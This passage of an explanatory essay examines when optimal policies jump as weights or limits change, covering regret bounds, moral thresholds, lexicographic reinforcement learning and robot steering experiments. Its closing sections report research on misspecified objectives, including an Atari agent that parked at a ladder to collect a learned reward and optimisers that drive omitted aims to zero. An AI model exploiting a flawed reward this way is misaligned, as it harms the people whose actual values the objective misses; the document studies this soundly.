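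The difference is small because an official with ρ = 0.99 only slightly prefers equality, and a small loss from sharing would outweigh that preference. If any division of the resource wasted 1% of it, an equal split would score only 0.997, and giving everything to one person would be better. The switch would then be at about ρ = 0.986 instead of 1. So the location of the jump depends on how much sharing wastes as well as on the official's attitude to inequality.

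People who think jumps reveal faults can reply that nobody's view of fairness should be this sensitive to small changes. That is good reason to doubt that ρ = 0.99 describes most people's values, since most would probably give up more than 1% of a resource to avoid leaving someone with nothing. But it is an objection to any ρ close to 1, not to the jump. An official who is almost indifferent to inequality should be almost indifferent between these divisions, as the formula implies.

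### What a slightly wrong weight costs

If jumps happen at ties, using a slightly wrong weight should lower the true score only slightly, even when it leads to a completely different policy. To prove this, let w be the list of true weights and w′ the list the designer used. Let v* be the list of expected totals, one per aim, for the policy that is best under the true weights, and let v be the list for the policy the optimiser chose. The true score of the chosen policy is w·v, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

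The regret under the true weights is

w·v* − w·v = w·(v* − v)

The optimiser chose v because it scores at least as well as v* under the weights it was given. That means w′·v ≥ w′·v*, or in other words w′·(v* − v) ≤ 0. Subtracting this quantity, which is zero or negative, from the regret cannot make it smaller, so

regret ≤ (w − w′)·(v* − v)

The right-hand side is the error in the weights multiplied by the difference between the two policies. If the possible totals are bounded, the regret shrinks towards zero as the error does, whether or not the optimal policy jumps.

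In the delivery example, suppose the true weight on speed is 0.51 but the service uses 0.49, so it chooses B instead of A. The true weights minus the weights used are 0.02 for speed and −0.02 for safety, and A differs from B by 10 for speed and −10 for safety. The bound is therefore 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The actual regret is 0.2, because A scores 5.1 and B scores 4.9 under the true weights. Choosing the opposite plan loses the service about 4% of the best available score.

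The bound also limits the loss in the earlier survey example, where the service had a 49% chance of choosing the wrong plan. Regret reaches its maximum of nearly a full point only if the true weight is at the very edge of the range. Averaged over the whole range, the expected regret is about 0.24 points. The service may well choose the wrong plan, but it should not expect to lose much, because most of the weights that would make it wrong are close to the switch.

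A similar bound holds for errors in the reward. If the reward is wrong by at most ε for every state and action, the score of any fixed policy is wrong by at most ε/(1 − γ). The error could overstate the chosen policy's score by this amount and understate the truly best policy's score by the same amount, so the regret is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 20ε when γ = 0.9.

These bounds are the most useful part of the case because they address a practical worry. An engineer who sees the reservoir policy change completely when the flood penalty goes from 1,000 to 1,001 might fear that a one-point error could be disastrous. It can't be if the objective includes the right aims and predicts the outcomes correctly, as long as a disaster would show up as a large loss in the true score. The bound on misweighting doesn't rule out a large loss when the objective omits an aim, because that aim's weight is then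 missing from w′. Large errors in the weights can also still cause large regret. If the true weight on speed were 0.9 and the service used 0.1, the regret would be 8 points, and the engineer would have no nearby jump as a warning.

### Jumps that designers cause on purpose

Designers sometimes cause a jump on purpose. When many policies are equally good on the main aim, adding a very small term to the objective can pick out the one they want, and Xu's result about ties guarantees that a suitable term always exists.

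Xu's main example is a 2025 experiment by Aggarwal and Welleck, who trained a language model to solve mathematics problems in roughly the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the user asked for. In the version Xu describes, a correct answer earned a reward of 1, and the model lost 0.0003 for each token its solution ran over or under the requested length. Missing the target by 100 tokens therefore lowered the reward by 0.03, far less than a wrong answer did. The trained models learned to follow the requested length and solved more problems than a comparison model with a hard limit on its tokens.

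Xu interprets this as a tie-breaker moving the model to a better policy. That description is reasonable when the misses are small, but the penalty grows with each token. A miss of 1,000 tokens lowers the score by 0.3, so a model would do better to accept a 25-point drop in its chance of answering correctly than to miss by that much. At that distance the penalty is a substantial aim, not a tie-breaker. A result at one penalty size also can't show whether the model's behaviour would change suddenly or gradually as the penalty grew from zero. Designers who wanted a gradual response could use entropy regularisation, which rewards randomness and gives actions of similar value similar probabilities.

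Even so, the example shows why being close to a jump is a poor sign of a fault. If the penalty were −0.0003 instead of 0.0003, it would reward missing the target, and the optimal policy would pick whichever of the equally correct solutions missed by the most. When a term affects the optimal policy by breaking a tie, the policy jumps as the term's coefficient crosses zero, so a designer who uses a small coefficient has deliberately chosen a value close to a jump.

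How close a coefficient is to a jump also depends on the units. A penalty of 0.0003 per token is the same as 0.3 per thousand tokens and gives the same optimal policy. The distance is meaningful only when compared with something else, such as the designer's uncertainty about the coefficient. Aggarwal and Welleck had no doubt that they wanted to discourage misses, so the jump at zero was well outside the range of values they would have considered.

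## The case that some values have sharp thresholds

The delivery service's customers care about speed and safety by degrees, so their values alone never require a sudden switch. Other values seem less gradual. Someone may believe that no profit justifies exposing workers to more than a certain dose of a chemical. That person will approve of a plan just under the limit and reject a similar plan just over it. An objective that expresses this view has to switch suddenly at the limit.

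Moral philosophers have defended priorities and limits of this kind for decades. Whether their arguments justify a particular jump depends on what the designer changed to produce it.

### Strict priorities and moral limits

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls's first principle gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the right to vote. His second principle governs social and economic inequalities. Rawls puts the two in lexical order, so the second applies only once a society has satisfied the first. A government therefore may not take the vote away from some citizens to increase economic growth, however large the increase. In a weighted sum, by contrast, a large enough gain on one aim always makes up for a loss on another.

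But Rawls thought the priority of liberty holds in full only when a society is well enough off for people to exercise their liberties effectively. The priority therefore begins at a threshold in social conditions, and he does not say exactly where it lies. He also accepted that lexical orderings are in general only approximations.

Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best consequences. Alexander (2000), in *Deontology at the Threshold*, describes the position of the legal philosopher Michael Moore, who calls himself a threshold deontologist. Moore holds that it is wrong to torture one innocent person to save two or three others, but that if enough people are at risk, the same act becomes permissible and perhaps even required.

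Larry Alexander objects that any such threshold is arbitrary. In *Deontological Ethics*, their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he and Moore ask why the threshold for torturing an innocent person should be 1,000 lives and not 900 or 2,000. They also describe the odd result that if 999 people are at risk and the threshold is 1,000, pulling one more person into danger may make it permissible to kill an innocent person to save all 1,000.

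Moore (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, replies that the more stringent obligation always takes priority, on both sides of the threshold. The duty not to harm the innocent person is more stringent below the threshold, and the duty to prevent the deaths is more stringent above it. This makes the threshold less arbitrary, but also more like an ordinary trade-off. If the duty to save lives gets stronger with each life at stake, the verdict changes where the two duties are about equally strong.

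Some deontologists let the threshold rise with the seriousness of the wrong, so that it takes less to justify stepping on a snail than on a baby. Alexander and Moore note, citing the economist Amartya Sen, that this version may recommend the same acts as a theory that judges acts by their outcomes but gives extra weight to the agent's own wrongs. Suppose someone counts killing a person as heavily as failing to prevent 1,000 deaths. With 999 lives at stake, killing is worse by the equivalent of one death, and with 1,001 it is better by one. The verdict changes sharply, but near the threshold the two options are almost equally bad by this person's own standards. This person also has no reason to endanger anyone else, since saving someone who was already safe gains nothing.

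If the threshold is fixed at 1,000 lives and does not come from a trade-off, killing is gravely wrong to save 999 lives and permissible to save 1,000, and killing and not killing are never nearly equal. Only this kind of threshold produces a switch that near-ties cannot explain. It is also the kind most open to the objection that it is arbitrary.

### One grave claim against many small ones

In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) imagines a health manager who can either save one young adult from dying of appendicitis or spare a number of other people a lesser harm. Voorhoeve thinks that preventing enough cases of paraplegia should take priority over saving the life, but that preventing mild, day-long headaches should not, however many there are. Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon defended similar views earlier, although Kamm argues that paraplegia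 is not serious enough to compete with death in every context.

On Voorhoeve's account, a person's claim to be helped is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would be without help. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The manager adds up the claims that count and helps the group whose claims have the largest total. Philosophers call this limited aggregation.

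The cut-off can produce abrupt changes. Suppose the claim of the person facing death has a strength of 100, and competing claims count only if their strength is at least 10. A billion claims of strength 10.1 then add up to 10.1 billion and easily outweigh the death, while a billion claims of strength 9.9 don't count at all. The verdict reverses even though the two sides' totals are never close.

Voorhoeve derives the cut-off from the principle that a claim counts if its holder could permissibly put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. People may use their own resources to prevent their own paraplegia rather than to save a stranger's life, but they may not do so to prevent a headache. The cut-off therefore depends on how much partiality towards oneself morality allows. People may find this easier to judge than a number of lives, though they can hardly judge it precisely.

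Limited aggregation also makes the best choice depend on options that nobody will choose. In one of Voorhoeve's examples, losing a finger is serious enough to compete with paraplegia but not with death. A manager who can either prevent a thousand cases of paraplegia or save a billion people from losing a finger should save the fingers. If the manager could also save one person from death, the finger claims would no longer count, and the manager should prevent the paraplegias instead. An optimiser that gives each option a fixed score cannot reproduce this pattern, because adding a third option leaves the scores of the first two unchanged.

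Critics are puzzled that the manager should find out whether the dying person can be saved, when the manager will not save that person anyway. Voorhoeve compares the case to keeping a promise. Someone who has promised a friend the use of a spare room may give it to an asylum seeker instead, but may not keep it empty just for privacy. Whether the friend has asked to stay therefore matters, even if the friend will not get the room. Mann's *The relevance view* recounts Patrick Tomlin's argument that limited aggregation also violates other plausible requirements of consistency.

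Some evidence suggests that people's judgements follow this pattern. Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people in which 63.9% said that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh one death but that no number of headaches could. Another 31.2% said neither could, and only 4.1% said both could, as someone who simply adds up well-being would. Most respondents were philosophy students at the London School of Economics or members of a philosophy mailing list, and Voorhoeve warns that people interested in the question were probably overrepresented.

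Voorhoeve also cites a 1990 case in which Oregon officials ranked treatments for Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. They recommended putting tooth capping ahead of treatment for terminal appendicitis on grounds of cost-effectiveness, and the public was outraged. But people who think enough capped teeth could outweigh a life might have been just as angry if they thought the officials had given teeth far too much weight. The philosopher Daniel Hausman attributes the outrage to compassion for the dying. He also points out that public health systems routinely treat minor ailments without much protest. Voorhoeve replies that minor ailments sometimes become serious, and that people may be willing to pay more for a system that covers them.

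### Objections from risk and from small steps

Strict priorities conflict with continuity, a standard assumption about choice under risk. Continuity is an axiom of expected utility theory, which scores a gamble by averaging the scores of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If someone ranks three outcomes as best, middle and worst, the axiom requires some gamble between the best and the worst to be exactly as good as getting the middle outcome for certain.

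Suppose the best outcome is a fast delivery, the middle one is a slow delivery and the worst is a fatal crash. If safety has strict priority over speed, any gamble that risks a crash is worse than the slow delivery, even if the chance of a crash is one in a trillion. Few people give safety this priority in their own lives, since people drive across town to save a little money despite the small risk of death.

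A defender of limits can apply the limit to the risk instead. Li and Czarnecki suggest ranking any policy lower once its chance of an unacceptable loss reaches a chosen level ε. The delivery service could accept a risk of one in a million and still refuse a risk of one in a thousand. This rule is more realistic, but it still violates continuity. As the chance of a crash reaches ε, the gamble goes from better than the slow delivery to worse without ever being equally good. A weighted sum of expected totals always satisfies continuity, so designers who use one have ruled out such limits.

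Another objection relies on comparisons between amounts of different goods. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, call one good strongly superior to another if any amount of the first is better than any amount of the second, and weakly superior if some amount of the first is better than any amount of the second. Most of the survey's respondents seem to think saving a life is at least weakly superior to preventing headaches.

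Superiority does not require a sudden change in value as the amount increases. Suppose saving a life scores 1, and preventing N headaches scores

0.9 × N / (N + 1,000,000)

Preventing a million headaches then scores 0.45 and preventing a billion scores about 0.899, but no number can reach 0.9. If we raise this ceiling to 50 for cases of paraplegia, about 20,400 cases match one life. These smooth curves give the same answers as Voorhoeve's cut-off, so we cannot tell from the survey whether people's values have a sharp cut-off or a ceiling. A ceiling has its own drawback, because it makes one person's headache matter less when many other people have headaches too.

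Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels challenge superiority with spectrum arguments. A slightly milder pain that lasts a hundred times as long seems worse than a year of torture, and a still milder pain that lasts a hundred times longer again seems worse than that. After enough steps, the pain is a faint itch that lasts for an extremely long time. If each step makes things worse, and if "worse than" is transitive, the itch must be worse than the torture. Temkin and Rachels took these arguments as a reason to doubt that "worse than" is transitive. Anyone who accepts transitivity and still thinks the torture is worse has to say that at least one of the small steps doesn't make things worse.

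*Value Superiority* and an earlier paper by the same philosophers, *Millian Superiorities*, examine how drastic the break has to be. Suppose that, in a series of goods, some amount of the first is better than any amount of the last. If enough of each good could always match any given amount of the one before it, we could start with that amount of the first good, swap it for enough of the second, then enough of the third, and so on. We would end up with an amount of the last good at least as good as what we started with, which contradicts the assumption. So if any two amounts can be compared, at least one good in the series must be weakly superior to the next one.

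None of the goods has to be strongly superior to its neighbour, so the break between neighbours can be less drastic than the difference between the two ends. In an invented example, one unit of the first good is worth 10, and more units add value without limit. One unit of the second is worth 6, and its total value approaches 11 as the amount grows. One unit of the third is worth 5, and its total value approaches 9. One unit of the first is better than any amount of the third, but enough of the second beats one unit of the first, and enough of the third beats one unit of the second.

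A break between two almost identical pains still looks arbitrary. One reply is that the boundary is vague. If someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time, eventually there is no heap, but nobody can point to the grain that made the difference. On one common account, there are many acceptable ways to draw the line between heaps and non-heaps, each with a break in a slightly different place. It is then true that there is a break somewhere, but no particular grain definitely marks it. Moore could answer "why 1,000 lives?" in the same way. Saving three people clearly does not justify torture and saving a million clearly does, but people's values do not fix an exact number in between.

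A computer program, however, needs an exact number. If any limit from 45 to 55 is a reasonable reading of people's values and the programmer writes 50, the optimal policy will switch at exactly 50. People's values support a jump somewhere in that range, but its exact location is a convention. A designer can defend having a limit without claiming that 50.1 is much worse than 49.9.

### What a limit predicts

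Suppose a factory is allowed to expose its workers to at most 50 units of a solvent. Plan X exposes them to 49.9 units and has a benefit of 100, while plan Y exposes them to 30 units and has a benefit of 60. The factory chooses whichever plan within the limit has the larger benefit.

| Exposure limit | Weight on benefit | Score of X | Score of Y | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 100 | 60 | X |
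| 50 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.6 | X |
| 50 | 100 | 10,000 | 6,000 | X |
| 49.8 | 1 | Over the limit | 60 | Y |
| 49.8 | 100 | Over the limit | 6,000 | Y |

Lowering the limit from 50 to 49.8 changes the best plan, and so would a new measurement that put X's exposure at 50.1. Changing the weight on benefit has no effect as long as the weight stays positive. If benefit combined several aims, such as output and quality, changing their weights could make the factory switch between two permitted plans. That switch would happen at an ordinary tie between the plans, and the exposure limit would not cause it.

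The best available benefit also falls from 100 to 60 when the limit passes 49.9. Berge's theorem does not rule out this drop, because moving the limit changes which options are allowed.

A threshold in people's values therefore predicts jumps when the facts or the limit itself change, but generally not when ordinary weights change. Saying that some values have thresholds is not enough to explain why the best policy jumps after someone adjusts a weight. Limited aggregation is a partial exception, because a claim's strength determines both how much it adds to the total and whether it counts at all. Lowering the strength of a billion claims from 10.1 to 9.9 looks like a small change of weight, but it removes them all from the sum.

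Li and Czarnecki describe a softer alternative to a hard limit for their investor, who cannot afford to lose more than 15. A designer can subtract the square of any loss beyond 15, so that a loss of 20 is penalized 25 points and a loss of 15.1 only 0.01. If the factory penalized exposure this way, plan X would lose only 0.01 points under a limit of 49.8 and would still be the best plan. Plan Y would be better only if the limit fell below about 43.6. The soft penalty is appropriate if harm increases gradually with exposure, but not if workers have a right not to be exposed beyond the limit.

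Engineers often represent a limit by a fixed penalty for breaking it, and a jump in the optimal plan can then indicate a problem. Suppose the limit on exposure is 50 and breaking it costs P points. Plan Z has an exposure of 51 and a benefit of 100, so it scores 100 − P. Plan Y stays within the limit and scores 60, so the better plan switches from Z to Y at P = 40. If the limit is real, Y is the right choice whatever the benefit of Z. A designer who sets P at 41 gets the right answer by one point, but if Z's benefit rose to 102, Z would score 61 and the optimiser would break the limit.

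The same reasoning applies to the reservoir whose best policy changes when the flood penalty goes from 1,000 to 1,001. If preventing floods has strict priority over power and irrigation, the penalty should be far from any point where power and irrigation can outweigh it. An engineer who believes in that priority therefore has a reason to suspect the objective, even though the same belief would make a jump acceptable if it came from moving a genuine limit.

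### Limits and priorities in reinforcement learning

A constrained Markov decision process has one reward to maximise and limits on the expected totals of other quantities. Suppose the delivery service wants to maximise average speed while keeping average safety at 5 or above, and can now choose a plan at random each day. Its best policy is to toss a coin between plan A (all speed) and plan B (all safety), which gives an average of 5 for both speed and safety.

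No weight makes this half-and-half mixture the only optimal policy. At a weight of exactly 0.5, it ties with A, B and every other mixture of the two.

The mixture also changes smoothly as the limit moves. If average safety must be at least s, the service should use B on a fraction s/10 of days, and its average speed will be 10 − s. Raising the requirement from 5 to 5.1 lowers the speed only from 5 to 4.9. So a strict limit need not cause a jump, as long as it applies to an average and randomising is acceptable. But half the deliveries in the original mixture have a safety of 0. If the service's customers want a safety of at least 5 on every delivery, limiting the average misstates their values.

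Another way to build in limits is thresholded lexicographic ordering, which Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári introduced to reinforcement learning in 1998 and Vamplew and colleagues developed further. The designer ranks the aims and sets a threshold for each one except the last. Gains beyond a threshold don't count. The optimiser compares options on the first aim and moves on to the next only if they tie.

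Suppose the delivery service puts safety first with a threshold of 4, and has to keep to one plan. B has a safety of 10 and the compromise plan C has a safety of 4, but safety above 4 doesn't count, so they tie and C wins because it is faster. This rule therefore selects the plan that no weighted sum would select. If the threshold rises to 4.01, C no longer meets it and B wins, so speed drops from 4 to 0. The jump is right if the customers need a safety of 4.01. If 4 was only a rough guess, the service gives up all its speed for an improvement that its customers may not care about.

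Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed algorithms for strict priorities without a fixed threshold. The algorithms first maximise the most important reward, then maximise the second reward among the policies that do this, and so on. The designer does not need to know in advance how much safety is achievable. If no policy could reach a safety of 5, a required minimum of 5 would have no solution, while a lexicographic rule would still find the safest policy available.

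An exact rule of this kind can be impractical, because a program that estimates values from experience seldom finds perfect ties. Skalse and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance, τ. In each state, the program keeps every action whose estimated value for the first aim is within τ of the best, then chooses among these by the second aim. They prove that once learning has settled, the loss on the first aim is at most τ/(1 − γ), which is 1 point when τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9.

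The tolerance can also cause jumps. Suppose one action scores 10 on the first aim and 0 on the second, and another scores 9.95 and 50. The program takes the first action if the tolerance is 0.04 and the second if it is 0.06, so this small change raises the value for the second aim from 0 to 50. A designer who adopts a lexicographic rule still has to ask whether people would care about a difference of 0.05.

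### Steering robots by priorities

Jia and How (2026), in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, compared an explicit priority with a weighted sum on robots controlled by a neural network. The network proposes paths by gradually refining random noise, and Jia and How adjusted these paths without retraining the network. Each path had a feasibility cost, such as for coming too close to an obstacle, which always took priority over its preference cost, such as for driving on a lawn.

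The priority method moves each path in the direction that reduces the preference cost. If this would not reduce the feasibility cost fast enough, the method adds just enough correction to make it fall at the required rate, which the barrier constant controls. The weighted-sum method instead adds a correction in proportion to a fixed weight, even when none is needed.

In a simulated task, a robot arm had to move a rod past six obstacles along a requested route, and touching an obstacle counted as failure. Jia and How varied each method's own setting over the same wide range and ran 40 attempts at each value.

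| Value of the setting | Success with the priority method | Success with the weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 75% | 35% |
| 0.01 | 77.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 90% |

The priority method succeeded every time at all tested values from 0.1 to 1,000, while the weighted sum did so only at 1. The 90% figures also overstate performance, because with a large weight the robot largely stopped following the requested route. The best weight also depended on how strongly the researchers steered the paths. A weight of 1 gave 100% success at one step size, but only 55.6% when the steps were four times as large. With the same increase in step size and an unchanged barrier constant, the priority method fell from 100% to 75%.

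Both methods had the same best result, so the experiment shows that one is easier to tune, not that it has better peak performance. The two settings also measure different things, so equal values do not mean equal strength. The results do not show jumps in the optimal policy either, because the tested values are far apart and the paths come from a network that Jia and How steered without searching for the best path.

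Jia and How's other experiments suggest that a fixed weight can replace a priority when costs stay within a similar range. The costs did so in a set of short tasks where a robot arm moved household objects, so one weight could work for all of them. The priority method succeeded 81% of the time and a tuned weighted sum 78%, and Jia and How claim no advantage for the priority method.

In a simulated delivery task, some routes were much longer than others and could build up a much larger penalty for driving on lawns. A weight that kept the robot's priorities in order on a short route could fail on a long one. Over 60 deliveries, the robot using the priority method reached the door 56 times on average and drove 2.6 metres on grass per delivery. With the best weighted sums, it reached the door about 50 times and drove more than 6 metres on grass per delivery. The priority method's routes were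 about 9 metres longer, which someone who cared only moderately about lawns might not accept.

Jia and How's experiments show what can go wrong when values have this structure and the objective leaves it out. They cannot show that people's values have it, because Jia and How chose the order of priorities themselves. In a simpler example, avoiding walls came first, then avoiding lawns, then keeping the path short. With weights of 30 on walls and 3 on lawns, the weighted sum avoided the walls and did about as well as the priority method. When the weight on lawns was raised to 10, the path went more than a centimetre into a wall in 189 of 200 attempts.

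## When a near-tie in the stated objective hides a large loss

If jumps happen only at near-ties, an engineer might ignore any jump that leaves the best available score almost unchanged. The regret bound supports this, because when a slightly wrong weight makes the optimiser choose plan B over plan A, the loss is at most the error in the weights multiplied by the difference between the plans.

The bound is undisputed, but it reassures an engineer only if the objective includes every aim that matters, so that only the weights are wrong, and the horizon is short enough that small errors do not add up to a large one. When either condition fails, two policies can score almost the same under the stated objective but very differently under people's actual values.

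### A harm that the objective leaves out

In the earlier example, the delivery service used a weight of 0.49 on speed when the true weight was 0.51. It chose plan B (all safety) instead of plan A (all speed) and lost 0.2 points. Now suppose plan B avoids traffic by sending the vans through residential streets at night. The noise does 6 points of harm to residents, and the objective does not include this harm.

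At the true weight, A is still worth 5.1, but B is worth 4.9 − 6 = −1.1. Choosing B therefore scores 6.2 points less than choosing A, although the two plans differ by only 0.2 under the stated objective.

The bound still holds if we add noise to the list of aims. The true weight on noise is 1 and the service's weight is 0, so the error is 1. Plan B is 6 points worse than A on noise, which raises the bound from 0.4 to 6.4. Omitting an aim gives it a weight of zero, which can be a large error even when the other weights are nearly exact.

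Leaving noise out of the objective causes harm even when no one sees a jump. A service with a weight of 0.3 on speed would choose B, and small adjustments would never change its choice, but residents would suffer the same 6 points of harm. In the table below, the service gives speed exactly the right weight, and its only mistake is ignoring the noise.

| Weight on speed (w) | Plan chosen | True value of A | True value of B | True value of C | Regret |
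|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.3 | B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.45 | B | 4.5 | −0.5 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.499 | B | 4.99 | −0.99 | 4 | 5.98 |
| 0.501 | A | 5.01 | −1.01 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.9 | A | 9 | −5 | 4 | 0 |

Regret is highest just below the jump. At w = 0.1, people care so much about safety that B's safety makes up for most of the noise. At w = 0.499, B's stated lead over A is only 0.02, which offsets almost none of the harm from the noise.

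The optimal plan would still jump if the objective included noise. The compromise plan C would be best when w is below 0.4 and A when w is above it, so the jump would occur at a different weight and between different plans.

### What the jump adds

The switch at w = 0.5 shows where an omission from the objective would matter most. It is no evidence that something is missing, because the objective omits noise at every weight. At w = 0.1, an omitted harm has to exceed 8 points before B becomes worse than A. That threshold falls to 4 points at w = 0.3 and 0.02 points at w = 0.499. Close to the switch, the stated aims give almost no reason to prefer either plan, so any omitted aim on which the plans differ is likely to determine which is really better.

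Suppose an engineer doesn't know what the objective omits, but thinks the omitted effects could favour either plan by up to 6 points, with every value equally likely. If B leads A by 4 points under the stated objective, A has a 17% chance of actually being better, and the expected loss from choosing B is about 0.17 points. If B leads by 0.02 points, the chance is almost 50% and the expected loss is about 1.5 points. By comparison, the survey error in the earlier example, which affected only the weights, caused an expected loss of about 0.24 points.

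The size of the jump also matters, because tied plans that are nearly identical usually have nearly identical side effects. Fast vans on main roads and slow vans on residential streets probably differ in noise, fuel use, drivers' hours and much else. An engineer who finds a jump between them therefore has good reason to list the differences between the two plans and check whether the objective counts each one. The engineer may find that it omits nothing important, in which case the jump was harmless.

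An omission is also easier to correct near a jump. At w = 0.49, B's lead over A is 0.2, so the optimiser would switch to A if the objective counted the noise at just over a thirtieth of its true weight. At w = 0.3, the optimiser would switch from B to C only if the objective counted the noise at more than half its true weight.

### Models of omitted and misjudged aims

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) gives an early mathematical account of the harm that can result from leaving aims out of an objective. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a robot gradually optimizes an objective that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so improving one attribute eventually means giving up some of another.

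Their example is a system that recommends online content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four scores. The squares of the scores can add up to at most 100, and no score can fall below zero. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 3 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 18. The best possible total is 20, with each score at 5. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, these end up at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1. The total may rise at first, as the system raises the low scores for revenue and engagement, before it falls below 18.

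Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. They also show that the optimisation must eventually push the person's utility below any given level if changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and if some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

All of this can happen without a jump in the optimal policy. The best combinations of revenue and engagement form a quarter circle, like the smooth front described earlier, so the optimal policy changes gradually as their weights change. Diversity and well-being stay at zero throughout.

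The model assumes that more of any attribute always uses up more resources. In *vojtakovarik's shortform*, the LessWrong user vojtakovarik argues that this assumption almost never holds and that the main results depend on it. Electric vans, for instance, might reduce both noise and fuel costs. This objection limits how widely the theorems apply, but it doesn't affect the delivery example, where the noise is a feature of one of the three plans.

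Objectives that include every aim can also go badly wrong if their trade-offs are far enough from the true ones. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studied such objectives in response to a suggestion in *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026). It proved that every point on the Pareto front, including the one people like least, is optimal for some objective that values all the right attributes. In its example, a restaurant's program has an objective that includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but it could still serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction altogether. The regret bound allows for this because the error in the trade-offs may be large.

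Cross and colleagues also show that an objective can match people's values almost everywhere and still have a terrible optimum. In their example, a program controls two railway switches, with four possible outcomes. People value the best outcome, in which both trains go straight on, at 0.9 and a crash at 0. The program scores the other three outcomes correctly but gives the crash a score of 1, so it chooses the crash. The crash beats the best outcome by only 0.1 in the stated scores, but choosing it loses 0.9 in true value. The bound for reward errors offers little protection here because it depends on the largest error in any state, not the average error.

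These results prove that such objectives exist, but not that designers are likely to write them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and they expect the most natural objectives that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people's values.

### Small errors over a long horizon

For a fixed reward error ε per step, the earlier bound of 2ε/(1 − γ) grows without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1. When ε is 0.01, the bound allows a loss of 0.2 if γ is 0.9 and 20 if γ is 0.999.

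Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, built a small example in which an agent can repeat the same mistake forever. It has three states:

- The *common state* gives a reward of 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with only a small probability, p, at each step.
- The *instrumental goal* is a means to an end. It costs 1 point per step, and the agent can either stay there or move on to the terminal goal.
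- The *terminal goal* is what people actually want. It gives a large reward, M, and then the agent returns to the common state.

People want the highest long-run average reward per step. If M = 100 and p = 0.01, an agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step at each goal. It earns 99 points every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, which is the best possible average. An agent that stops at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step, which is the worst.

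Suppose the designer mistakenly gives the instrumental goal a reward of x because it leads to something good. An agent that stays there earns x per step, while one that keeps moving earns (x + 100)/102. Under the condition Marklund and colleagues derive, staying becomes optimal in this case when x > pM/(1 + p), or about 0.99.

| Stated reward for the instrumental goal | Stated average if the agent moves on | Stated average if it stays | Optimal policy | True average |
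|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (correct) | 0.97 | −1 | Move on | 0.97 |
| 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | Move on | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1 | Stay | −1 |
| 5 | 1.03 | 5 | Stay | −1 |

When the reward for the instrumental goal rises from 0.98 to 1, the best stated average rises by only about 0.01, but the true average falls from the best possible value to the worst.

A reward of 1 instead of −1 is a large error, even though the difference is only 2 points and the terminal goal is worth 100. The agent can collect the mistaken reward at every step but the 100 points only about once in 102 steps, so an error of 2 points per step is about twice the best average that any policy can achieve.

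The bound for wrong weights holds here, and the actual loss nearly reaches it. If we treat the fraction of time spent at each goal as an aim and that goal's reward as the aim's weight, the bound is 1.98 points per step and the actual regret is 1.97. An engineer would go wrong by comparing the error with the largest reward instead of with what the agent can earn per step.

With a shorter horizon, the designer could make a much larger error before it changed the optimal policy.

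| Discount factor (γ) | 1/(1 − γ) | Stated reward at which staying becomes optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.97 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1.09 |
| Long-run average | No limit | 0.99 |

At γ = 0.9, the 100 points from moving on outweigh many small rewards for staying, because later rewards count for little. At γ = 0.999, an agent at the instrumental goal can expect so many more steps that the small rewards outweigh the 100 points. With a stated reward of 1.1 for staying, the stated totals are 1,100 for staying and 1,088 for moving on, a difference of about 1%. The true totals are −1,000 for staying and about 1,066 for moving on.

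Marklund and colleagues state their main result in terms of a blend of a state's true reward and its value, which is the reward an agent can expect from that state onwards. In the example, the instrumental goal has a reward of −1, but its value is about 97 points higher than the common state's because it is one step away from 100 points. If the designer's reward is 97.9% true reward and 2.1% value, the optimal policy is already to stay at the instrumental goal forever.

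They prove that for any share of value, however small, some choice of M and p makes the blended reward's optimal policy the worst possible one. For a 10% share, M above 900 and p below 1/30 are enough. The result depends on choosing M and p after the error is fixed, because in any one version of the example a small enough error is harmless.

This kind of error could arise when a program learns a reward from people's choices. Suppose people compare short clips of a game and prefer those that end closer to the goal. A common learning method assumes they judge only the reward within each clip, so it rewards being close to the goal. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps from the same starting point, and the program has unlimited data, the learned reward is the value of each state plus a constant.

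They connect this to a 2018 experiment in which Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. The theory predicts this behaviour, but the behaviour alone does not show whether the two policies were nearly tied. Finding out would require varying the learned reward.

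Designers can encourage progress without creating this trap by using the additions described earlier, which cancel along any path. These reward the agent for reaching a promising state and penalize it for leaving, so staying put earns almost nothing extra.

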